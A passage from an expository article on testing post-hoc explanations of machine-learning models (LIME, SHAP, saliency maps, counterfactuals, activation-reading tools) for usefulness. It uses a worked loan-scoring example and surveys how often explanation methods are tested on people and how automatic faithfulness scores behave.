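# Testing Post-hoc Explanations of AI Models for Prediction, Trust and Debugging

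## Post-hoc explanations and the uses claimed for them

A post-hoc explanation is an account, produced after a machine-learning model is trained, of why the model gave a certain output or how it tends to behave. Usually a separate method produces the explanation, though a language model can also write one about its own answer. People need these explanations because many models in lending, medicine and criminal justice are black boxes, either because they use too many learned numbers for anyone to follow the calculation or because the company that owns them keeps it secret. Developers of explanation methods commonly say that explanations let people predict what a model will do, trust it to the right degree, and find its faults.

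A lender or a court could instead use a model that people can read. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) distinguishes transparency, where a person can see how the model works, from post-hoc explanation, which extracts useful information from a model without necessarily showing how it works. Lipton's example of transparency is FICO, the American credit-scoring company, which used logistic regression (a weighted sum of the inputs, turned into a probability) and gave interpretability as a reason.

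Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that only interpretable models should be used for such decisions. An explanation that matched the black box perfectly would itself be the model, and nobody would need the black box. Any simpler explanation must therefore be wrong somewhere. If it agrees with the model in 90% of cases, it misleads the reader in the other 10%, and the reader cannot tell which cases those are.

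Like Rudin, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) prefer readable models where feasible, but they note in *Position* that nobody knows how to build a large language model that way, so post-hoc methods are often the only tools available. Lipton also points out that models of a readable type are not always readable, since a deep decision tree or an unwieldy list of rules can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. Rudin shows that explanations are imperfect, but experiments are needed to find out whether an imperfect explanation still helps someone do something.

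### The main methods, on one loan

Suppose a lender scores applicants from two entries, income and debt, both in thousands of pounds:

$$f(\text{income},\text{debt}) = 5 + \text{income}\times\left(3-\frac{\text{debt}}{10}\right)$$

The lender approves any score of 50 or more. One applicant earns £30,000, owes £20,000 and scores 35, so the lender refuses the loan. The average applicant earns £40,000, owes £10,000 and scores 85. The scoring formula is short enough to understand without an explanation, so it is convenient for checking explanation methods. In this example, the loan officer sees only the scores.

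**LIME.** Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed fitting a simple model to the complicated one in a small neighbourhood of the input. LIME makes variants of the input, runs the model on each, and fits a linear model g to the results, giving most weight to the variants closest to the original. For text, the variants lack some of the words; for images, some patches turn grey. The fit minimises

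$$\sum_{z}\pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z)-g(z)\big)^2,\qquad \pi_x(z)=\exp\!\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

where D is the distance between the variant z and the original x, and σ sets the width of the neighbourhood. A cap on the number of features keeps the result short.

In the loan example, the four variants move income and debt £1,000 up or down. With an income of £29,000, the model gives a score of 36.9 for a debt of £19,000 and 31.1 for a debt of £21,000. With an income of £31,000, the scores are 39.1 and 32.9. All four variants are equally far from the applicant, so they get equal weight, and the best linear fit adds 1 point for each extra £1,000 of income and subtracts 3 for each extra £1,000 of debt. The fit is less accurate further from this applicant. For the average applicant, it predicts 75, while the model gives 85.

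**Shapley values.** LIME is a feature attribution: it gives each part of the input a score for its contribution to the output. SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, is another, and it borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. Let F be the set of features and v(S) the average score the model gives when the features in S keep the applicant's values and the rest vary as they do across all applicants. The attribution to feature i is

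$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big]$$

The features are revealed one at a time, and each feature's contribution is the resulting change in the average score, averaged over every possible order. With two features there are two orders, each with weight one half. If income and debt are unrelated among applicants, the average score starts at 85 and becomes 65 when only income is revealed, 45 when only debt is revealed, and 35 when both are revealed.

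| Order | Effect of income | Effect of debt |
|---|---|---|
| Income first | 85 to 65: −20 | 65 to 35: −30 |
| Debt first | 45 to 35: −10 | 85 to 45: −40 |
| Average (Shapley value) | −15 | −35 |

The two values add up to −50, which is the applicant's score minus the average score. Lundberg and Lee prove that no other additive attribution has this property, gives nothing to absent features, and never lowers a feature's share when its contribution to the model grows. The values are still easy to misread. With the debt unchanged, an average income would raise the applicant's score by 10 points, not by the 15 that an income attribution of −15 might suggest.

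**Gradient saliency maps.** *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) starts from the linear model, where the size of a weight shows how much its input matters. An image classifier is highly nonlinear, but a linear function approximates it near any one image. The weights of that function are the derivatives of the class score with respect to the pixels, and one backward pass through the network computes all of them. The map shows the absolute value of each derivative, so the brightest pixels are those where a small change would move the score most. For the loan applicant, the derivatives are 1 for income and −3 for debt, as in LIME's fit, so the map would show 1 for income and 3 for debt.

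**Counterfactual explanations** describe a small change to the input that would have changed the output. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, designed them for people affected by a decision, who may want to understand it, contest it, or get a different one next time. Our applicant would have got the loan with an income of £45,000 (the income figures are from their example) or with a debt of £15,000. The change in debt is smaller in pounds, and a combination of the two would be smaller still. But Wachter and colleagues do not require the smallest change, since some things are easier for a person to alter than others, and they suggest offering several explanations.

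The remaining kinds of explanation apply to neural networks, mostly language models, so suppose the lender now uses a language model to read the application as text.

**Activation-reading tools.** Between the words that go in and the words that come out, a language model computes long lists of numbers, its activations. A single number in such a list often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that rewrites the list as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary of "features". In the version of Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, it turns an activation vector x into coefficients c and then back into an approximation of x:

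$$\mathbf{c}=\mathrm{ReLU}(M\mathbf{x}+\mathbf{b}),\qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}}=M^{T}\mathbf{c},\qquad \text{loss}=\lVert\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\rVert_2^2+\alpha\lVert\mathbf{c}\rVert_1$$

ReLU sets negative values to zero. The first part of the loss penalizes reconstruction error, and the second penalizes using many features. The features have no labels, so another language model reads passages where a feature is active, writes a description of it, and then tries to predict from that description where else the feature will be active. In the loan model, one feature might respond to mentions of unpaid bills.

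Newer tools produce sentences directly. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) describes one such tool, the activation oracle, which is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The investigator copies activations from the lender's model, adds them to the oracle's activations at placeholder positions in a prompt, and asks, for instance, whether the applicant has a steady job. Training the oracle requires questions with known answers.

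In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train a natural-language autoencoder, which consists of two models. The first describes an activation in words, and the second rebuilds the activation from those words alone. Training rewards both models for accurate rebuilding. This objective does not require the descriptions to be true, and they sometimes contain false details.

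**Self-explanations.** The easiest method is to ask the model to explain its decision. It might write that it turned the applicant down because a debt of £20,000 is high for an income of £30,000. The model generates this explanation the same way it generates any other text, and nothing in that process ensures that the stated reason is the actual reason for the decision.

### Three uses as measurable questions

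Ribeiro and colleagues offered LIME as a way to decide whether to trust a prediction, choose between models and fix a bad model. Lundberg and Lee open by saying that interpreting a model's output "engenders appropriate user trust" and gives insight into how to improve the model. Testing such claims requires specifying what a person would do differently if the claims were true.

Predicting a model's behaviour is the simplest use to measure. The test is whether people who have seen the explanation predict the model's outputs better than people who have not. The ability to predict these outputs is called simulatability. In a forward test, the observer gets a new input and predicts what the model will do with it. In a counterfactual test, the observer already knows the model's output on one input and predicts what happens when that input changes. For an applicant with an income of £60,000 and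 a debt of £25,000, someone who has memorised LIME's two slopes would predict a score of exactly 50 and an approval, but the model gives 35 and declines.

The usual measure is the difference in accuracy with and without the explanation. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, divide that difference by the room left for improvement:

$$\text{normalised gain}=\frac{\text{accuracy with}-\text{accuracy without}}{1-\text{accuracy without}}$$

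A rise from 60 to 70 per cent is then a gain of a quarter. A negative value means that the explanations misled.

Trust needs more care because the word has several meanings. Lipton lists confidence that a model is accurate, a feeling of ease with it, and willingness to hand over control, which depends on *which* cases the model gets wrong as well as how many. Ribeiro and colleagues separate trusting one prediction enough to act on it from trusting a model enough to deploy it. None of these is good in itself, since trusting a bad recommendation does harm. Tests can measure whether explanations make reliance more appropriate, meaning that people follow the model more often when it is right and reject it more often when it is wrong.

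A hypothetical example shows why a test must count separately how often people follow right and wrong outputs. A model makes 100 recommendations to approve or decline loans, and 80 are right. Without explanations, a loan officer follows 60 of the right ones and rejects 10 of the wrong ones, making 70 correct decisions. With explanations, the officer follows 72 of the right ones but rejects only 2 of the wrong ones, making 74 correct decisions. Trust and accuracy have both risen, but overreliance, or following wrong outputs, has nearly doubled, from 10 cases to 18. The officer has become more compliant with a model that is mostly right, and the same habit would cost money on a harder batch of applications, where the model is wrong more often.

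An explanation is useful for debugging if it helps people find and fix a model's faults. Ribeiro and colleagues mention a medical model that relies on patient ID numbers because these happened to correlate with the diagnosis in the data. This error is hard to spot from predictions alone, but easy if an explanation lists the ID as a reason. A loan model could rely on application numbers in the same way. A test would measure how many investigators identify the fault, how long they take, and how often they report a fault in a sound model. It would then measure whether fixing the fault makes the model do better on new applicants.

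### What a test of use requires

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, sort evaluations into three levels. Functionally grounded evaluation uses a formula instead of people to score the explanation, for example on how few features it mentions. Human-grounded evaluation has people do a simplified task, such as volunteers guessing the loan model's decisions. Application-grounded evaluation has users do their actual job, such as loan officers deciding on live applications, and it costs the most.

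Doshi-Velez and Kim argue that the evaluation should match the claim. They consider automatic scores, which take little effort to produce, most appropriate once experiments with people have shown that the scored property matters. Much of the field has skipped that step, and user tests are scarce. Tests in which a second AI system predicts the first one's outputs don't fit neatly into this scheme, because they use the same task as the human tests but involve no people. How far their results carry over to people is a separate question.

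At any level, a test of use has to start from a defined task. Jessica Hullman, in *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, uses decision theory to define the task as a set of possible actions, an uncertain state of the world, and a rule that scores each action once the state is known. The loan officer can approve or decline, and the uncertain state is whether the applicant will repay.

The task must also leave room for improvement. If nearly everyone repays, approving everyone is close to the best policy, and no explanation could improve decisions much. Hullman adds that an ideal decision-maker who knew exactly how income and debt relate to repayment would gain nothing from an attribution, because it only reworks information already in the application. If real officers gain, it is because they had overlooked some of that information or weighed it badly.

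The experimenter must know the right answer. This is easy for prediction, since one can run the model. Testing reliance requires knowing how each case turned out. Debugging is the hardest to test because nobody has a full list of the faults in a real model, so researchers often plant one. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) simulate both the data and the classifier, so they also know the correct explanation. Their participants look at artificial time series, where common sense doesn't help. If the model decided on loans, people could guess many of its decisions from the general idea that debt is bad, and researchers would mistake that prior knowledge for an effect of the explanation.

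A baseline guards against part of this. The baseline is the same task with the same information, including the model's prediction, but without the explanation. An explanation has to improve on this baseline, and the improvement is called the uplift. But Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* that, for sufficiently complex models, several popular methods add nothing to what the prediction already reveals about the model's other outputs.

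A test that relies on human judges also needs a placebo, which is text or a picture that looks like an explanation but carries no information about the model. For the loan officer, it could be a bar chart with random bars. Any explanation may lead people to slow down, look at the application again, or feel reassured. If the random bars help as much as SHAP's, the content of SHAP's bars did not produce the benefit.

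### Faithfulness, plausibility and usefulness

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation faithful if it accurately reflects the reasoning process behind the model's output, and plausible if people find it convincing. The tests on the previous pages concern a third property, usefulness. An explanation can have any one of these properties without the other two.

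A printout of every multiplication inside a neural network is perfectly faithful but convinces and helps nobody. Shorter explanations can have the same problem to a lesser degree. Moshkovitz and colleagues note that an explanation may be correct but too coarse to give any insight. Rudin gives the example of a husky photograph whose saliency maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look essentially the same. The maps show which part of the picture the network uses, but not how it uses it.

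An explanation can be plausible without being faithful. For example, the lender could train a text generator on rejection letters written by experienced staff and attach its output to the model's decisions. An applicant might then read that two years in the same job was too short. The reason is sensible and fluently written, but the scoring formula does not include time in a job. Jacovi and Goldberg warn that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because a judge or an official will take it for the model's actual reasoning.

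An explanation can be useful even if it has nothing to do with how the model works. Jacovi and Goldberg show this with an invented system whose heat map highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users trust the sensible-looking maps, reject the silly ones, and make better decisions. That system still relies on some maps looking plausible. Another system could do without this by printing a circle beside each decision when the model is right and a square when it is wrong. Nobody would mistake the symbols for reasons, yet an officer who had learned the code would make better decisions.

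Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that better decisions are not evidence of faithfulness. Better predictions of the model's own output are more contested as evidence. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* uses them to measure faithfulness, on the principle that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model does on related inputs. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) uses much the same test to measure usefulness.

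An example from Rudin shows the difference between the two readings. Most models that predict reoffending use age and criminal history but do not explicitly use race. Because race is correlated with both age and criminal history in the data, an explanation that cites race can match the model's outputs fairly well, and an observer who relied on it would have some success predicting ordinary cases. The error becomes visible only when someone changes the race in a record without changing age or criminal history. The explanation then implies a different prediction, but the model's output stays the same.

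## How often published methods are tested on people

Several teams have counted how many papers on explainable AI report a test with human participants. The share ranges from under 1% to about 20% for the field as a whole and is somewhat higher for cancer imaging, but it is less than half in every count. Much of the spread arises because the teams drew on different pools of papers and identified tests in different ways.

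### Counts of the literature

For *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022) searched twelve major computer science conferences from 2014 to 2020 for papers with a title word beginning with "explain", "explanat" or "interpret". They found 606. Removing workshop papers and others that did not fit left 361, of which 312 introduced a new explanation method. Of those 312, one in five evaluated the method with users, 58% evaluated it quantitatively, and one in three offered only anecdotal evidence, meaning a few examples where the explanation looked reasonable. Such examples prove little, because the authors may have picked the best ones, and because an odd-looking explanation can come from a bad method or a bad model.

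Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) tried to cover the whole field in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*. With a librarian's help, they searched Scopus, a large database of academic papers, and found 18,254 papers whose titles or abstracts contained the abbreviation "XAI" or a phrase such as "explainable AI" or "interpretable machine learning". A second search narrowed these to the 253 that also contained a phrase such as "human evaluation", "user feedback" or "end-user interview". Three people scored each of these. They set aside 16 as off topic and found that 128 of the other 237 included some kind of study with people.

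Those 128 papers are 0.7% of the 18,254. Suh had expected 30 or 40%, according to MIT Lincoln Laboratory, where the team works. The other 109 papers used terms associated with human testing but did not test their explanations on people. Some of their authors argued that their method was explainable by design and so did not need testing. Others trained a system on data from people, or compared its output with human labels, but never asked anyone to use the explanations.

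Moshkovitz and colleagues looked at a narrower pool, papers from the three leading machine-learning conferences: NeurIPS and ICML in 2023 and 2024, and ICLR in 2024 and 2025. They selected abstracts with words such as "explainable" or "interpretability", then used Google's language model Gemini 2.5 Flash to identify the papers that were mainly about explaining models, which left 617. Gemini then answered 20 yes-or-no questions about the claims in each paper. According to its answers, 77% of the papers mainly propose a new method, 56% report an experiment on faithfulness, and 11% report a user study. The share reporting a user study was between 9 and 11% at each conference.

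So about five papers test faithfulness, which does not guarantee usefulness, for every one that tests anything on people.

### Why the percentages differ

Suh and colleagues' figure of 0.7% is low partly because of their second search. That search looked for phrases that pair a word like "user" with a word like "evaluation", "test" or "interview", but "user study" was not among them. If an abstract mentioned "a user study with 200 participants" and used none of the listed phrases, the search excluded the paper before anyone read it. The team did not check the roughly 18,000 excluded papers, so 0.7% is a minimum. Suh and colleagues reply that even a tenfold increase would bring the share to only 7%.

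The number of papers a search finds depends heavily on its wording. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI*, searched for pairs of terms such as "explainable AI" and "user study" and selected 97 core papers from five years. Pičulin, Petek and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI Cannot Advance Without Better User Studies*, collected 607 papers with user studies, nearly five times as many as Suh and colleagues found. If all 607 had been among the 18,254, the share would have been 3.3%.

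The difference between Nauta and colleagues' one in five and the 11% at recent machine-learning conferences could be due entirely to the mix of venues, rather than to a decline over time. Nauta and colleagues included CVPR, a computer vision conference, and ACL, a conference on language processing. When Moshkovitz and colleagues applied their questions to papers from the 2025 editions of both, 19% of the CVPR papers and 20% of the ACL papers reported a user study.

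The 11% is also not specific to post-hoc methods. Only a quarter of the papers at the three machine-learning conferences claim to be mainly about post-hoc explanation, while half are about models designed to be interpretable from the start. Moshkovitz and colleagues do not break down the user studies by type of method.

Moshkovitz and colleagues checked Gemini's labelling by answering the questions themselves for 25 random pairs of a paper and a question. They agreed with the model on 22 of the 25 (88%), but with so small a sample, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from 70 to 96%. The pairs were also spread over 20 questions, so probably only one or two of them concerned user studies.

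The error rate on that question is probably lower than 12%. Gemini reported user studies in less than 12% of the 617 papers. If it had wrongly answered yes for 12% of the papers without one, it would have reported about 12% even if no paper had one. User studies are also fairly easy to recognise. The result was similar across conferences, which suggests that random errors are few, though Gemini could have made the same kind of mistake everywhere.

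A fair estimate is that between one in ten and one in five papers on explanation methods at major machine-learning, vision and language conferences test them on people. Nobody has a good figure for the literature as a whole.

### The quality of the user studies

A user study may not show whether an explanation helped anyone, and Pičulin and colleagues examined their 607 papers with this in mind. They report that most of the studies lack reproducibility, a discussion of limitations, a comparison with a baseline, or placebo explanations, and that the participants and setting in most studies bear little resemblance to the real ones.

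The missing comparisons are the most serious problem, because without a baseline and a placebo nobody can tell whether the content of an explanation made any difference.

Suh and colleagues found similar weaknesses in the 128 papers they reviewed. Thirteen did not give the number of participants, and three gave only an approximate one. Some studies had just two or three domain experts, and many recruited college students to judge tools meant for pilots, doctors or security analysts. Many only asked participants whether they found the method explainable, or had them choose between the authors' explanation and an obviously worse one with grammatical errors or faulty logic. Such questions measure plausibility, so the fluent rejection letter that cites time in a job would score better than a true account of the scoring formula.

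Cancer imaging is a useful field to examine because the intended users, mostly radiologists and oncologists, are easy to identify. In *Explainable AI in Cancer Imaging*, Fotopoulos, Ladakis and colleagues (2026) searched Scopus and the biomedical database PubMed for work published from 2017 to 2024. From 2,715 records they kept 371 studies that applied explanation methods to scans such as mammograms, CT and MRI. In 82% of them the explanations were purely post-hoc, usually heat maps or feature scores such as SHAP's.

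Just over half of the studies (193) reported any check of the explanations. In 104 studies (28% of the total), the check relied mainly on clinicians or other users. Another 74 combined several kinds of check, usually including expert feedback. People therefore checked the explanations in between 28% and 48% of the studies, a far higher share than in the general counts.

Part of the gap comes from how papers were counted. Fotopoulos and colleagues excluded papers that mentioned explainability only superficially, which removed many papers that would likely have counted as untested from the denominator. They also accepted many kinds of expert feedback as validation, including interviews and surveys. In most cases the experts only judged whether an explanation looked plausible. If a radiologist agrees that a heat map sits on the tumour, this shows that the explanation makes sense to her, but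 not that it improves her diagnoses.

Only 12% of the studies reported building the model into a decision support system, which is software that advises clinicians as they work, and 17.5% shared their code. Ten studies relied on numerical measures, but most of these assessed the accuracy of the model's predictions, which is weak evidence of how good its explanations are. Mammography studies reported checks more often (77%) than MRI studies did (43%).

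### What the counts leave out

All these counts are of papers, but a method can be introduced in one paper and tested on people in another. If ten papers each introduced a method without a user study and an eleventh tested all ten on people, only 9% of the papers would contain a user study, though every method would have had one. The counts could also overstate how many methods are tested, if dozens of user studies all tested LIME and SHAP while newer methods went untested. To find out whether the counts understate or overstate testing, someone would have to follow individual methods through later papers.

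Moshkovitz and colleagues acknowledge that user studies are more common at conferences on human-computer interaction, which their survey does not cover. A low count at machine-learning conferences is less worrying if researchers in other fields test the methods presented there. But the three conference series in the survey presented about 475 new methods (77% of 617) in roughly two years, and researchers elsewhere could probably test only a small part of them. Suh and colleagues did not limit their search to machine-learning venues, but they leave the comparison between venues to future work.

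Some tests of use do not need participants. If an explanation method reveals that a classifier relies on a spurious correlation, and removing the correlation makes the classifier more accurate on new data, the researchers have evidence that the method helps with debugging. By Gemini's labels, 76% of the 617 papers claim to demonstrate a concrete benefit of this general kind, but Gemini did not judge whether the experiments supported those claims. *Explainability Research Must Focus on Foundations rather than Ad hoc Methods* (Srinivas, 2026) gives a less encouraging account. Srinivas, one of Moshkovitz's co-authors, helped organise a workshop on explainable AI in practice at NeurIPS 2023. The organisers asked for work on applications and received surprisingly little, although one paper that stood out used explanations to improve the manufacture of solar cells.

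The counts also do not show whether the explanations helped, and the published studies may not be a fair sample. *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021) describes a publishing culture that discourages large user studies of existing methods, especially when the methods fail, because such papers contain no new method. If that is right, published user studies make explanations look more helpful than they are.

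### Does every method need a user study?

Researchers usually defend papers without user studies by citing the expense. Moshkovitz and colleagues suggest, though only from anecdotal experience, that machine-learning researchers avoid these studies because they are slow and expensive. Nauta and colleagues collect other arguments from the literature. Small changes to a method's settings can generate thousands of different explanations, far more than anyone could show to volunteers. Testing too early can lead researchers to abandon a good idea or pursue a poor one. Crowdsourcing platforms, where many researchers find participants, often pay badly, and results from one user study are rarely comparable with those from another.

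Critics of user studies also worry that participants prefer simple explanations that match their expectations, which would penalise methods that reflect the model more accurately. This is a good reason not to ask people which explanation they like. The concern applies much less to tests in which participants predict the model's output, because a pleasant but misleading explanation will lead them to wrong predictions.

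Suh and colleagues do not accept practical difficulties as a reason to skip testing on people. They acknowledge that people are biased and representative samples are hard to find, but argue that the datasets researchers use to measure accuracy have the same problems. ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, took a long time to build and contains biases, yet the field relied on it. They also compare an untested explanation method to a drug sold without clinical trials. That comparison suits a tool that doctors will use on patients, but it sets too strict a standard for a first paper on a new technique, as long as the authors do not promise that the technique helps anyone.

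Moshkovitz and colleagues criticize only methods that claim to be useful to somebody, and exempt work on the internals of models that aims at scientific understanding. Suh and colleagues make a similar exception for scientific discovery. If a model helps a chemist find a new principle, other chemists can check the principle directly, so it does not matter whether a volunteer finds the explanation clear. Suh and colleagues believe that such cases are a small minority, but they have not counted them. In the sample of 617 papers, 19% are mainly about mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out the computations inside a network. Some of these would qualify for the exemption for work on model internals, but not if they also recommend their method for debugging or oversight.

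### Foundations or new methods

Moshkovitz and colleagues think the counts are a sign that researchers invent methods before agreeing on what an explanation should achieve or how to measure it. Only 11% of the papers in their survey claim to give a formal definition of explainability or interpretability. They want definitions, evaluation and practical use to take priority over new methods, though they do not ask researchers to stop developing them.

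One objection they discuss is that many current methods may be so flawed that building a theory around them would waste effort, and it might be better to drop them and explore. They answer that foundations can be clear goals and tests for future methods, and don't have to be theorems about existing ones. Another objection is that new methods may give practitioners something useful now, while foundational work takes years. They agree that developing new methods can be faster, but argue that a good theory would save researchers from many dead ends.

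The hardest objection to answer is that explainability research might mature as deep learning did, with methods that work long before anyone can explain why. Moshkovitz and colleagues reply that deep learning had a clear sign of progress, increasing accuracy on shared benchmarks, and that explainability research has nothing comparable.

This reply is convincing, but it supports only part of their programme. Deep learning progressed without much theory because it had good measurements, which suggests that explainability research needs reliable tests more urgently than formal definitions. Srinivas hopes for an equivalent of ImageNet, a single challenge that everyone accepts as a measure of progress. The position paper, however, does not recommend one universal benchmark, because users and their goals differ between fields. Separate benchmarks for separate tasks, such as predicting a loan model's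 decisions or finding a fault in an image classifier, would address that concern.

To keep costs down, Moshkovitz and colleagues, like Doshi-Velez and Kim, would use human studies to validate automatic scores, but would do so separately for each task. For example, if more stable explanations helped people find faults in a classifier, later papers could use stability as a score for that task and run human studies only occasionally.

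## Automatic scores and mathematical limits

Most automatic scores are meant to measure faithfulness. Nobody has a list of a real model's true reasons, so these scores measure faithfulness indirectly, for example by how much the model's output changes when the supposedly important features are removed.

### Deleting and inserting features

A deletion test removes an input's features one at a time, from highest to lowest attribution, and records the model's output after each removal. If the attributions rank the features well, the output should change early. An insertion test starts from an empty input and restores the features in the same order, so a good ranking should bring back the original output early.

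Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein (2024), in *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework*, use a version for text. Comprehensiveness is how often the model's answer changes when the top-ranked words are missing. Sufficiency is how often the answer stays the same when only those words remain:

$$\text{Comp}=\frac{1}{s|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\sum_{k}\mathbb{1}\big[f(x\setminus T_k)\neq f(x)\big],\qquad \text{Suff}=\frac{1}{s|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\sum_{k}\mathbb{1}\big[f(T_k)=f(x)\big]$$

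Here D is the set of texts, T_k holds the k top-ranked words of text x, s is the number of values of k, and the bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. Sun and colleagues compared explanations that score single words with explanations that score pairs of words or pairs of phrases. Single-word explanations did best on comprehensiveness, and phrase-pair explanations did best on sufficiency, the other half of the same test.

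Much depends on what "remove" means. The lender's formula from the introduction was 5 + income × (3 − debt/10), in thousands of pounds, and the average applicant earned £40,000 and owed £10,000. A new applicant who earns £30,000 and owes £12,000 scores 59, which is enough for approval.

| | Income | Debt | Larger effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slope, as in LIME | 1.8 | −3 | Debt |
| Shapley value | −19 | −7 | Income |
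| Change in score if the average replaces the entry | +18 | +6 | Income |
| Change in score if the entry rises by £1,000 | +1.8 | −3 | Debt |

LIME and SHAP rank the two features in opposite orders, but neither ranking is wrong. SHAP does better on a deletion test that replaces each entry with the average, because it also compares the applicant with average ones. LIME does better on a test that changes each entry by £1,000, because it also measures the effect of small changes. Researchers often delete a feature by setting it to zero instead. Here, setting income to zero would lower the score to 5, whereas setting it to the average would raise the score to 77. Zero can also be a real value, so setting debt to zero describes an applicant with no debt rather than one whose debt is missing.

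Deletion tests also depend on the model giving meaningful outputs for damaged inputs. A photograph full of grey patches is unlike anything in the training data, so the output may change because the picture is strange rather than because the missing parts mattered. *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration* (Decker, Tresp and Buettner, 2025) found that common classifiers for tables and images were badly calibrated on inputs altered in the ways that explanation methods alter them. A well-calibrated model is right in 70% of the cases where it reports 70% confidence.

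Decker and colleagues prove that this error directly affects the measured importance of a set of features. Their remedy rescales the model's confidence by an amount that depends on how much of the input is missing. They designed it for explanation methods such as LIME and SHAP, but deletion tests give the model the same kind of damaged input. The rescaling could improve a deletion test that tracks probabilities, but it never changes which answer the model ranks first, so it would not change the comprehensiveness score above.

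### Removing features and retraining

One way to deal with strange inputs is to train a new model on them. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced this test, called ROAR ("remove and retrain"). The researcher ranks the pixels of every image by attribution, replaces the highest-ranked ones (for example, the top 10%) with a constant value in both the training and test images, trains a new network on the result, and measures its accuracy. Because the new network was trained on images with blanked-out pixels, if it is less accurate, the missing pixels must have carried useful information. The paper reports that on artificial data with known informative features, accuracy after retraining held steady until 75% of the inputs had been removed and informative features began to disappear.

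Retraining takes a lot of computation. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) compared eight attribution methods at five levels of removal, with three training runs for each combination, for a total of 120 networks. It used CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny images, because that many runs on the much larger ImageNet were not feasible.

A deeper problem is that the test examines a new model instead of the one that needed explaining. Suppose loan applications list both total debt and monthly repayments, but the lender's model uses only the debt. An explanation that names debt is correct. But if someone deletes the debt column and retrains, the new model can learn to use the repayments instead, so its accuracy hardly falls and the correct explanation scores poorly. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* acknowledges that accuracy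 may not drop until every redundant copy of a feature is removed.

*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) found that ROAR and a related score, ROAD, also have a persistent bias linked to how blurry a map is. A method may therefore get the best score because it smooths its maps.

### Randomising the model

A saliency map cannot help anyone debug a model if a completely different model would produce the same map. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) presents two tests based on this observation.

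The model-randomisation test computes a saliency map for a trained image classifier, then replaces the classifier's learned weights with random numbers layer by layer, starting at the output, and recomputes the map after each step. A variant randomises one layer at a time and leaves the others alone. The label-randomisation test shuffles the labels of the training images and trains a second network until it has memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. This network does no better than guessing on new images, so its maps should look different from those of a network trained on the real labels.

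Plain gradient maps passed the randomisation test, as did GradCAM, which takes gradients at the network's last convolutional layer and produces a coarser map. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, failed because its maps did not change even as the randomisation destroyed everything the network had learned. These maps closely resemble the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that finds outlines without a trained model.

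Integrated Gradients had a mixed result. This method averages the gradient along a straight path from a baseline, such as a black image, to the actual image, and multiplies the average by the difference between the two images. The shape of a bird was still visible in its map after several blocks of layers had been randomized. The attributions also kept a similar ranking by size, but when their signs were included, the correlation between the maps fell to zero almost at once. The similarities remained largely because the multiplication copies the picture into the map whatever the gradient is. Someone who looked only at the maps could easily mistake one from a randomized network for a real explanation.

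Failing this test is a good reason to reject a method, but passing it proves little. A map of random numbers computed from the model's weights would pass, because it would change completely when the weights changed. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) proposes an image classifier that produces its own maps. It reports low similarity between the maps before and after randomisation and takes this as a sign that the highlighted regions are what the model sees, but the result shows only that the maps depend on the weights.

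Whether a method fails a sanity check can depend on the images used. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) put two objects in each picture, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one network to recognise the digit and another to recognise the shape. Guided Backpropagation, which had failed earlier checks, passed this one because it highlighted the relevant object for each network and gave a visibly different map for a random network. When a picture contains only one object, a faithful map and an edge detector may both trace its outline, which makes them hard to tell apart.

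### When scores and methods disagree

Guided Backpropagation thus fails one randomisation test and passes another. Integrated Gradients provably satisfies completeness, which many researchers consider a mark of a sound attribution method. But *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* found that Integrated Gradients identified important pixels poorly under ROAR, while GradCAM did well.

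Different explanation methods also tend to give widely different results, according to evidence cited by Günther and colleagues, including work by Krishna and co-authors. The loan example shows that this can happen without any error, because LIME and SHAP measure different things. An applicant who wants to know what a small change would do needs the slopes, while someone asking why this applicant scored below the average needs the Shapley values. Another automatic score cannot settle which explanation is better until someone has decided what the explanation is for.

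### The impossibility theorems

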